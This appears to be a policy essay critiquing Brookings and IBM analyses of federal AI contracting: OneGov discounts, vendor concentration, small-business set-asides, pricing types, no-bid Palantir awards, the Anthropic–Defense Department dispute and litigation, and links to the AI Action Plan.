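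Civilian AI use is also concentrated in a few agencies, though much less than contract value is. Five large agencies reported over half of the uses in each of the three years. The 11 small agencies that took part in 2025 reported a combined 60 uses, or 2% of that year's total.

### Low prices under OneGov

Heavy discounts are another reason that widely used AI can barely appear in spending data. In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, began negotiating government-wide prices with software companies under its OneGov program. That August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Google then offered Gemini for Government for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered its Grok models for 42 cents per agency until March 2027.

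At OpenAI's price of $1 per agency, all 441 federal agencies could have bought ChatGPT for a combined $441. Even if their employees had used it every day, the Brookings totals would not have visibly changed.

These were introductory prices. When a discount ends without an extension, the agency has to pay a newly negotiated price or give up the tool. If the new price were $20 per user per month, the annual bill for an agency with 10,000 users would rise from one dollar to $2.4 million, with no increase in use. For 500,000 civilian employees, the same price would total $120 million a year, about a ninth of the potential value of all non-defense contracts in the 2026 batch.

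Future reports could therefore show a surge in civilian AI spending caused simply by discounts ending. They could also show little change if competition keeps prices low or agencies decide that the tools aren't worth the full price. Agencies that have built their daily work around one company's product will have less bargaining power, which is presumably partly why companies sold it so cheaply.

### National security and individual freedom

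Denford and colleagues worry about the effects of so much defense spending, and argue that the benefits for national security have to be weighed against the effects on individual freedom and on how the country wages war. They expect AI in warfare to remain legally and ethically contested until there are agreed limits on its use.

The department's share of contract value is a poor guide to how much freedom is at stake, although the worry is reasonable. The $90.7 billion total combines software that finds corrosion on helicopters with software that picks targets. Focusing on it also draws attention away from civilian agencies with more direct power over people in the United States. The Justice Department reported 170 AI uses that support law enforcement in 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security reported 86.

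Outsiders often can't tell how carefully agencies manage these risks. The Trump administration requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings found that over 85% of the deployed uses in this category lacked some of the required information, such as details of testing, monitoring and appeals, though this doesn't prove that agencies skipped the safeguards. Agencies also removed 32 uses from the higher-risk category between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. They explained over half of these removals by saying that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

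### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Denford and colleagues illustrate their worry with a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In the undisputed facts of its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down.

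In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI had made possible new things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department switch vendors if it wanted to.

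Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026 but refused to let any company veto military operations. The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

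The department and Anthropic publicly described fairly similar limits, but disagreed mainly about who should set and enforce them. The department wanted to be bound only by the law and its own decisions, while Anthropic also wanted two limits in the contract.

The department's best practical argument was that a commander could not realistically wait for a vendor's permission in the middle of an attack. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic answered that its limits were purely contractual, and that it could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut the model down once it was running on defense systems.

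Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

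The formal designation followed in early March. In a supporting memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and alleged that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

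A large buyer can have much more power over an AI company than its payments suggest. The record of Anthropic's $200 million defense agreement showed only about $2 million obligated, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Many defense contractors used Claude in their own products, and over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

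Thirteen civilian agencies also took steps to cut off Claude, among them the Treasury, the State Department and HHS. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for other agencies. Trump's order covered the civilian agencies, though Denford and colleagues blame the supply chain label for "effectively ending" the government's work with Anthropic beyond the Pentagon. The break was not complete when their report appeared in May. A court had blocked the measures in March, and by April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

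### The two court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had designated it under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. The California case concerned Section 3252, a defense procurement law, and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

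Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already running on defense systems. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so its remaining reason for the measures was distrust of the company itself.

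Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The restrictions had been in place for two years, but the department had not raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. She also ruled that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing any business with it.

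The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. It added that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which would make little sense if it only wanted to punish speech. Its remaining technical concern was that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivery. The department tests new models before using them, and Lin noted that the record did not explain why those tests would miss such a change.

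Lin accepted only some of Anthropic's arguments. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for five of the civilian agencies on one claim because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions. She also said the Defense Department could still choose another AI vendor.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thought the ruling gave the military too little credit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces real uncertainty when a vendor it depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason to choose a different vendor, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

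The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the label.

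On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found no constitutional violation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The rulings are in tension, since both courts considered claims that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But they concerned different laws, and the California case also covered much broader measures. If both rulings stand, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't ban those contractors from all business with Anthropic. The agencies that Lin ruled against also can't enforce Trump's order to stop using the company's products.

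The department was already replacing Claude before the appeals court ruled. It expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

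## Whether the federal AI market is maturing

Denford and colleagues conclude from the contracts that the federal AI market is maturing but "has not reached full maturity". They don't look at another ordinary sign of a mature market, which is that several firms sell similar products. When the Defense Department dropped Claude, it expected to move its classified AI work to other companies' models within about eight months, which a buyer can do only if similar products are available.

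The Brookings analysis relies on a general account of how markets mature. In a young market, agencies don't yet know what they need, so they spread small research contracts among many small firms. They repay the firms' costs because nobody can set a sensible price in advance. As agencies learn what works, they buy more of it from large firms at fixed prices, and more firms become able to supply it. The 2026 contracts have some features of each stage.

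| Sign | Young market | Mature market | The 2026 batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Many small firms | Large firms | Large firms dominate the value, but 87% of vendors have one or two contracts |
| Pricing | Government repays costs | Fixed prices | More firm-fixed-price contracts, but order-dependent ones hold most potential value |
| Competition | Only one firm can do the work | Several firms compete | Competition is the most common approach, but agencies skipped it for many contracts |

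Denford and colleagues write that their first article named two signs of a maturing market, the entry of large firms and the emergence of large fixed-price contracts. The 2022 Brookings report predicted that large firms would enter, but it doesn't mention fixed-price contracts. Its other sign was a shift from research towards hardware and software. The 2026 report's figures by industry can't be used to test that prediction, because they repeat those from 2024. The arrival of large firms is the only sign they both predicted in 2022 and later checked, so it deserves more weight than signs they added afterwards.

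### Large and small vendors

Dawson and colleagues say Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC now dominate total contract value. The top vendor in the first batch was AI Signal Research, which probably matched the search only because of its name, so part of the change since then may come from better data.

Large firms may also have entered the market for reasons unrelated to its age. In 2022, Brookings expected them to grow quickly because they already knew federal decision makers and often bought smaller companies, which are advantages in a federal market of any age. Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC were major government contractors long before the AI boom. If their existing customers began asking for AI as part of larger technology projects, both would appear in the data as big AI vendors without having beaten competitors for AI work.

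Purchasing policy favors large vendors too. In July 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to consolidate common purchases through GSA, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Fewer, larger contracts tend to suit firms that can supply the whole government.

MITRE fits the argument especially badly. It is a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, which usually fund such centers without competition and reimburse their costs. A big MITRE contract would suggest a mature market if judged by the vendor's size, but probably a young one if judged by pricing and competition.

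The share of small vendors has not obviously fallen. In the main category of the 2022 report, 245 of 307 vendors, or 80%, had a single contract. For the next batch, Larson and colleagues found 72 firms with more than one new contract and none with more than four, which implies that between 79% and 82% of vendors had just one. The 87% in the 2026 report covers vendors with one or two contracts, so it isn't directly comparable, but it is consistent with no change.

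Counting contracts is also a poor way to tell small vendors from large ones. The Army's agreement with Palantir replaced 75 contracts with one, so a company can have fewer contracts as its business grows. A firm with one $10 billion agreement and a firm with one $100,000 study would both be in the 87%.

Checking whether the same firms stay on top would be more informative. Only one company in the top ten of the first batch, MORSE Corp, was also in the top ten for new contracts in the second. AI Signal Research won no new contracts, and Palantir went from no contracts to first place. Turnover was high, though false matches in the first batch probably exaggerate it. Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton were prominent in both 2024 and 2026, which is a modest sign that the market is settling.

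### Contracts reserved for small businesses

Agencies can set a contract aside so that only certain kinds of firms may compete for it. Denford and colleagues report that about 34% of the 1,743 contracts, or roughly 590, were set aside for small businesses. Another 12 contracts, 0.7% of the total, were set aside for small firms owned by veterans with service-related disabilities.

The Brookings analysis lists one contract in each of two categories for women-owned firms, "women-owned small business set-asides" and "women-owned small businesses". The second is probably another kind of set-aside and not a count of companies. The federal procurement database has separate codes for ordinary competitions among women-owned firms, for awards to them without competition, and for firms whose owners are economically disadvantaged.

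None of these numbers measures how many contracts each group won. Suppose an agency signs 100 AI contracts, reserving 34 for small businesses and opening the other 66 to everyone. Small firms win all 34 reserved contracts and 20 of the open ones, for a total of 54. If women-owned firms won ten of those 54, they hold 10% of the agency's contracts even though the agency reserved none for them.

Small firms therefore received at least 34% of the contracts, and women-owned firms received at least the two set aside for them. Dawson and colleagues overlook this in their IBM summary, where they write that "only one contract went to a women owned small business". They also call small firms' participation alarmingly low without mentioning the 34%, and refer to a "decline", although neither earlier Brookings report counted set-asides.

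The Small Business Act's government-wide goals use another measure, the share of prime contract dollars, meaning money under contracts that firms hold directly with the government. The goals are 23% for small businesses, 5% for small businesses owned by women and 5% for those owned by service-disabled veterans. A dollar counts towards a goal if it goes to an eligible firm, whether or not the agency reserved the contract for such firms.

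So it doesn't follow from the 34% that AI contracting beats the 23% goal, or from two set-asides that it misses the 5% goal for women-owned firms. Small firms could have a third of the contracts but very little of the money; if the roughly 590 reserved contracts had an average potential value of $3 million, they would account for less than 2% of the $91.8 billion.

Denford and colleagues find it hard to tell whether the low numbers for women and disabled veterans result from President Trump's order against diversity, equity and inclusion programs or from older barriers in federal contracting. The first step would be to check whether these groups really won so few contracts. A researcher could count the winners directly, because federal records include each vendor's characteristics as well as the type of set-aside.

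Any shortage of small AI vendors would also need to be compared with the rest of the federal market. Bloomberg Government's analysis of all federal contracting in fiscal year 2025 described the largest contractors as dominant and the tier of small firms as shrinking. If small firms are losing ground across federal contracting, the same trend in AI would be weak evidence of anything specific to AI. The 34% could even mean that AI is unusually open to small firms, but we can't know without the same figure for other contracts.

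### Fixed prices and open-ended prices

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the vendor bears any cost overrun. Denford and colleagues interpret the growing number of these contracts as evidence that agencies and vendors know enough to "confidently cost out the work". The increase alone is weak evidence, because the batch has 3.6 times as many contracts as the previous one, so the number of fixed-price contracts would have grown even if their share had stayed the same.

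A rising share of fixed-price contracts would be better evidence, but procurement rules could also explain it. *12.207 Contract type*, a section of the federal acquisition rules, directs agencies to use fixed prices for commercial products and services, with some exceptions for services billed by the hour. An official who buys 500 chatbot licences will therefore normally sign a fixed-price contract, even if no one in the office understands what the chatbot can do.

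The rule is much older than the AI boom, so it can't explain an increase by itself. The kind of AI that agencies buy may have changed. In 2019 an agency that wanted to analyse documents might have paid a firm to build a system, and by 2025 it could license one. Trump also ordered agencies in the spring of 2025 to buy commercial products wherever possible, and the acquisition rules changed to match. Each switch from custom research to a commercial licence would add a fixed-price contract to the data.

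That would still be a kind of maturity, since an industry with finished products to sell is further along than one with only research to offer. But the progress would mostly be the technology companies'. Denford and colleagues go further and claim that the government has learned what AI work involves and what it should cost.

GAO found the opposite. Officials at all five agencies it reviewed said that AI costs were hard to understand. For the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle, vendors proposed AI targeting software with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, that would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. The software's price was clear, but the two sides were far apart on what it was worth. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for cheaper terms.

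Fixed prices will be an even weaker sign of a maturing market in the next Brookings report. On 30 April 2026, Trump ordered agencies to rely more on fixed-price contracts (Federal Register, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, 2026). Officials who want another type of contract must notify the head of their agency and sometimes get approval (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, 2026). The order came a month after the Brookings data end, so it did not cause the increase Brookings found, but it may well cause the next one.

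Denford and colleagues think that order-dependent contracts, which leave pricing to each order, hold most of the potential value because agencies want to experiment. But these contracts are all umbrella agreements, which the government uses for purchases of every kind, including office furniture and medical equipment, as GAO explains. Their use for AI is therefore not evidence that agencies are still experimenting with it.

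The Brookings analysis also treats contracts that repay a vendor's costs as a sign of immaturity. Some of those in the 2026 batch add a fixed or performance-based fee, while others pay no fee or require the vendor to bear part of the costs. GAO confirms the basic logic, since agencies may use these contracts when they can't define the work well enough to estimate its price. But that describes research in old industries as much as in new ones, which is presumably why the April order makes an exception for research and development on major systems. Cost-type contracts show that agencies are still paying for AI research, and they will probably keep doing so as long as that research continues.

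### Contracts without competition

Agencies awarded most AI contracts through one of two competitive routes. In the first, which federal rules call "full and open competition", any qualified firm can bid. In the second, "full and open competition after exclusion of sources", the agency first excludes some bidders. Small-business set-asides normally use the second route, so some of the contracts that the Brookings analysis counts as competitive were open only to small firms.

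A "significant number" of contracts had no competition. Denford and colleagues think this is because agencies believed only one firm had the necessary AI capability, which they take as a sign of an immature market. That is plausible for a new technology with a single inventor. But agencies also become more dependent on their suppliers as a market gets older. After years of using a firm's software, an agency may have only one possible supplier because its staff know the product, its data are stored in the product's format, and replacing it would interrupt the work.

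A Defense Department memo shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. On 4 August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, told the department's acquisition chief and its comptroller to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027". He also told them to work with the military departments, as needed, to find more money through the end of 2028. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reported that Feinberg had issued the one-page memo, while Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*, called it a draft.

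Feinberg did not specify which products the department would buy or where the money would come from, and he gave no legal reason for choosing Palantir without a competition. According to *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026), the accepted reasons include urgency, national security, essential follow-on work and the lack of any other responsible supplier. Agencies have to document which one applies.

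The department defended the memo as "standard practice". An unnamed official told Vincent that the department routinely issues similar memos about many companies to modernise purchasing and speed up production. The official linked this memo to Business Operators for National Defense, a program started in February 2026 that brings business executives into military procurement. The official declined to give examples involving other companies.

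Some of the missing detail may have an innocent explanation. Feinberg was telling officials to find money, not signing a contract, so they could still have documented a legal reason later. They could also have placed orders under an existing agreement, such as the Army's, which is open to the rest of the department. The published accounts of the memo do not indicate which they intended.

Feinberg's stated reason was that Palantir was already helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. He did not argue that no other company could do the job. His reasoning fits dependence on an established vendor better than it fits the paper's explanation. But this is only one case, and it came more than four months after the paper's data end.

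Palantir's wider record is consistent with dependence but doesn't prove it. The company has received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, about half of it without competition, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. Across all federal contracting, the share awarded without competition rose from 12.6% in the first half of 2025 to 14.8% in the first half of 2026. Some of the uncompeted AI contracts may therefore reflect a general trend unrelated to AI.

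Palantir has come out ahead even under a purchasing method designed to attract new firms. The Defense Department uses this method, called a "commercial solutions opening", to buy innovative commercial technology through a simplified procedure. Palantir won $27 million of these contracts in fiscal year 2025, or 40% of the unclassified total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). But that total was less than $70 million, and a single $19.6 million award made up most of Palantir's share, so a different decision by one office could have put another company first.

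Palantir has also complained of being shut out. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has spent eight years building a replacement for a Cold War intelligence system. Palantir argued that the agency was wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product. A senior national security official told Axios that the White House wants any company to be able to compete. If Palantir is right about the facts, at least one large defense agency has avoided depending on the company by paying for custom development, behavior that Denford and colleagues associate with a young market.

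A researcher could sort the uncompeted contracts in the Brookings data into first purchases and follow-on work. If most were first purchases of new technology, that would support the analysis's explanation. If most went to firms that already had the agency's business, the contracts would be better evidence that agencies depend on their existing vendors.

### What would count against maturity

The Brookings analysis treats large vendors and fixed prices as signs that the federal AI market is maturing. It takes small vendors as a sign that the market is "healthy and still evolving", and all other pricing as evidence that it has further to mature. Almost any large market contains some of each, so "maturing but not mature" would fit the data in nearly any year.

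An old market with very few suppliers and a difficult product can look immature by the pricing and competition signs in the Brookings analysis. For example, the US Navy has bought nuclear submarines for about 70 years, but only two shipyards build them today. The Navy can't hold much of a competition between two yards that share the work, and it has often repaid the builders' costs on new designs.

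The series is also inconsistent about what stage the government has reached. In 2022, Brookings described the government as "very much in an experimental phase". Two years later, Larson and colleagues saw "a shift from experimentation to implementation". In 2026, after a reported tenfold increase in obligations, Denford and colleagues concluded that the government was "still in the experimental phase of AI". They mention the earlier shift in their introduction but don't explain why it seems to have reversed.

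Both findings can be true, because an agency can use one AI system every day while testing another. Larson and colleagues noted that research and experimentation were continuing. But in that case "experimental" describes particular projects rather than the whole government, and they would need to report how much of the money goes to experimental projects and how much to systems in regular use. The shift they saw in 2024 also rested largely on contract vehicles with no recorded spending, so it may have been smaller than it looked.

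A claim of maturity would be more convincing if the authors named in advance the results that would count against it. Here are some that would:

- The leading vendors change almost completely from one batch to the next.
- Fixed prices become no more common among contracts for custom AI work, where officials have a real choice.
- Agencies give up most of their pilots instead of paying to use the systems regularly.
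- Agencies pay very different prices for the same product because they don't know what others paid.

The contract data could answer the first two questions. The others require someone to ask the agencies what happened after they signed.

### How agencies buy AI

GAO did something close to that in its April 2026 review, which examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. The purchases included 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results don't generalize to all federal AI buying, but they do show what some of the contract records represent.

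GAO found that agencies were still experimenting with ways to buy AI at the end of fiscal year 2025, and judged it "too soon to tell" which would work best. This finding is better support for Denford and colleagues' conclusion than the evidence they gave. However, it concerns how agencies buy AI and is less informative about the technology itself. For example, the Defense Department's Maven system was in heavy use while officials were still working out how to write its contracts.

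Maven began without clear requirements because the department wanted it quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts didn't specify what the vendors owed. They have been adding performance measures to the follow-on contracts. They also tried several vendors under small contracts before committing to larger ones. This is a sensible way to experiment, but it would look like a scattered, immature market in the Brookings data.

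Other agencies learned similar lessons from problems with their own purchases. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but did not get the rights it needed to share the results with state and federal partners. VA officials lacked the technical experts to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. They also told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product may no longer be new.

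Three of the 13 systems are no longer in use. VA tested one that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, then retired it because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. The emergency agency retired its damage-assessment system and another that helped communities write disaster plans. Retiring a system that isn't worth its cost can be good management rather than a sign of failure, but these retirements suggest that some of the AI in the contract totals was still being tried out.

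GAO also gives a reason to doubt that a shift from services to products would be a sign of a maturing market, as Brookings proposed in 2022. Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services, and it concluded that buying AI as a service can often be the better choice. A model's accuracy can decline as conditions change, so an agency needs someone to keep testing and adjusting it. Agencies might therefore spend most of their AI money on services even in a fully mature market.

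A vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not requested to software the agency uses to track building maintenance. Such additions can give agencies useful tools quickly, but they also leave officials with AI systems whose contracts have no terms for AI. One GSA official compared the AI products now available to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned against committing to one that could lose its market, as AltaVista did to Google.

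Agencies were not recording what they learned from buying AI. In 2022, Brookings warned that the government was "largely relearning the same lessons from multiple projects". Four years later, officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. VA did not write down why its suicide-prevention system had fallen short, even though it had several related projects under way. GAO recommended that the four agencies whose purchases it reviewed start collecting such lessons systematically, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

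## Whether the spending follows the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, about eight months before the end of the 2026 batch. Denford and colleagues treat the batch as spending "presumably under the direction" of the plan. In the IBM summary, Dawson and colleagues drop "presumably" and write that the plan "has dramatically accelerated federal investment". This causal claim needs stronger evidence than a finding that agencies bought the kinds of things the administration wanted.

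### The plan's three pillars

The plan is a long list of recommended actions for federal agencies. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* counts 15 sub-sections in the first pillar, on innovation. Most of them have little to do with federal purchases and cover topics such as deregulation, open models, worker retraining, manufacturing, scientific data and fake evidence in court. The second pillar covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third covers exports of American AI, controls on advanced chip sales, tests of powerful models for security risks, and biosecurity.

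In AGORA's copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), three passages in the innovation pillar bear directly on what agencies buy. One covers adoption across the government. The administration wants GSA to run a "procurement toolbox" that lets any agency easily choose among several models. It also wants every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one, with training.

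Another passage is about the Defense Department, which the administration wants to "aggressively adopt AI". The department is supposed to list the tasks it could automate, build a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The third passage calls for new procurement guidelines, so that the government contracts only with developers of large language models (LLMs) whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

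None of these passages sets a spending target. An agency could follow the plan by giving all its staff a $1 chatbot, or go against it by spending $100 million on a model that fails the bias test. Total contract spending is therefore a rough measure of whether agencies are following the plan.

Denford and colleagues nonetheless use the contracts to judge all three of the plan's pillars. They find innovation "strongly supported" because the number, value and variety of contracts have grown. They can't tell how much of the money goes to data centers, so they reach no firm conclusion on infrastructure. They see no clear sign of international leadership, since most of the spending is on defense. The IBM summary repeats two of these conclusions but calls the infrastructure pillar "also supported", without citing any new contracts.

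### Contracts signed before the plan

The 2026 batch starts in September 2023, so about 16 of its 30 months came before Trump took office and about 22 came before the plan. The rules that put the plan's ideas into contracts came after the plan itself.

| Date | Event | Months of the batch remaining |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump takes office | 14 |
| 3 April 2025 | White House budget office issues memos on using and buying AI | 12 |
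| 23 July 2025 | Administration publishes the AI Action Plan | 8 |
| 30 September 2025 | Memo on buying AI starts to cover new solicitations | 6 |
| 11 December 2025 | Memo on unbiased models takes effect | Under 4 |
| 19 October 2026 | GSA's AI contract clause takes effect | None |

The plan may have had little influence even on the contracts from the last eight months, because large purchases take a long time to prepare. The Defense Department had announced its agreements with frontier AI companies by 14 July 2025, nine days before the plan came out. The Army announced its $10 billion Palantir agreement eight days after the plan, but it can't have negotiated a deal to replace 75 contracts in that time. The Brookings data may not include these agreements, but they are among the best-known AI deals of the period.

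Officials probably knew what the administration wanted before it published anything, which is a reason to credit its general push for AI with some of the growth. But that is a different claim from the one in the IBM summary, and it still leaves out the first 16 months.

A purchase is consistent with the plan if it does something the plan recommends. The plan caused the purchase only if the agency would otherwise have bought less, bought later or bought something else. If the hypothetical Army contract for finding corrosion on helicopter blades dated from May 2024, before the plan was published, it would be consistent with the plan, but the plan could not have caused it.

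Much of the spending from before the plan will match it, because the plan continues some earlier policies. For example, Breaking Defense traced the plan's recommendation on "Responsible AI" in the military to ethical principles from Trump's first term, which Biden's officials turned into detailed checklists.

The published totals don't show how much money agencies committed after the plan. If spending through 2024 followed the pace in Stanford HAI's earlier figures, about $6.35 billion of the $7.2 billion would date from after 2024. If agencies committed that money evenly over the 15 months after 2024, about $3.4 billion came after the plan. Slightly more than half of the $7.2 billion could therefore predate the plan, even if nearly all of it came after 2024.

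Monthly totals of obligations would be much better evidence:

- A steady rise from late 2023, with no change of pace after July 2025, would suggest that the plan made little difference.
- A jump in early 2025 would point to the new administration, or to something else that changed at that time.
- A jump that began a few months after the plan would be consistent with the IBM summary's claim.

The totals should be based on the date of each obligation rather than the date the contract was signed, because an agency can add money in 2026 to a contract it signed in 2024.

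A jump after July 2025 could still have other causes. The federal budget year ends on 30 September, and agencies hurry to commit money before it expires, so the fair comparison for August and September 2025 is the same months of 2024. The Defense Department also adopted its own AI strategy in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave every military department, combatant command and defense agency 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow the strategy's lead projects, as Perez reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. The plan may also have led officials to write "AI" in more contract descriptions.

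Denford and colleagues also describe the first batch's scattered contracts as "a chaotic spending profile under then-President Biden", but by their own dates, Trump was president for 48 of that batch's 63 months and Biden for only 12.

### The innovation verdict

Denford and colleagues describe the innovation pillar as a push to eliminate regulations and contracting practices that hold back AI. But a rise in contracts doesn't show that there are fewer regulations, since agencies might sign more because products have improved or budgets have grown, even if the rules stay the same or multiply. To test for deregulation, one would have to look at the rules themselves, or at whether agencies now take less time to go from request to signed contract.

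They also credit agencies with "creative use" of different contract types, but most of those types are much older than the AI boom.

I think there is a better argument for the Brookings verdict. Government adoption and military adoption are both sub-sections of this pillar, and signing an AI contract is direct evidence of adoption. That would support the verdict for two of the 15 sub-sections, though not for the pillar as a whole.

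Some adoption barely appears in the spending data, as with the OneGov discounts. GSA's USAi platform, which is close to the "toolbox" in the plan, was free to agencies. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that 15 pilot agencies were using it and many more were on a waiting list.

Spending on research, another part of the pillar, does not appear to follow the plan. The administration promised in the plan to prioritise investment in AI research, but a budget supplement from the federal program that coordinates computing research puts AI research and development at $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, down $523 million, or about 23%, from the year before. GovWin IQ notes that agencies have another $988 million of AI-related research in other categories.

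The supplement attributes cuts in most of its research categories partly to efficiency savings. It also says agencies have usually invested more in priority areas than they requested, so the final drop may be smaller. Still, a planned cut of nearly a quarter is hard to reconcile with calling the whole pillar "strongly supported".

### Data centers and infrastructure

Denford and colleagues are right that the contracts can't settle the infrastructure question. They cite an estimate that the United States had 4,011 data centers in March 2026, nearly eight times as many as any other country, and a forecast that demand will triple by 2030. But the estimate counts buildings across the whole country, not federal purchases. A single count also can't show growth, and many of the buildings must be older than the plan.

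The IBM summary treats the same two numbers as support for the pillar, but at most they show that the country already had many data centers. A private company that builds a data center in Virginia for its own customers may help meet the plan's goal, but a keyword search of federal contracts would miss the project because it has no federal contract.

Federal contracts are a poor measure of progress on the plan's infrastructure pillar, because most of it concerns permits and regulation. The administration wants to exempt many data center projects from lengthy environmental reviews, make federal land available for them, and connect new power plants to the grid faster. All of these efforts could succeed without any AI contracts. Better measures would be permit times, the number of projects on federal land, and new generating capacity.

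The pillar's plan for high-security military and intelligence data centers should eventually show up in contracts. The Defense Department has since requested $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure. Some of these contracts would be classified, but others should be public.

Denford and colleagues could also have done more with their data. Their June article mentions that some of the AI contracts were classified as construction. The value of those contracts would not capture all federal spending on AI infrastructure, but it would at least partly answer the question the researchers left open.

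### International leadership and security

The full title of the third pillar is "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security". When Denford and colleagues judge it, they shorten this to "leading in international diplomacy" and reason that the military is unlikely to share its AI advances with other countries.

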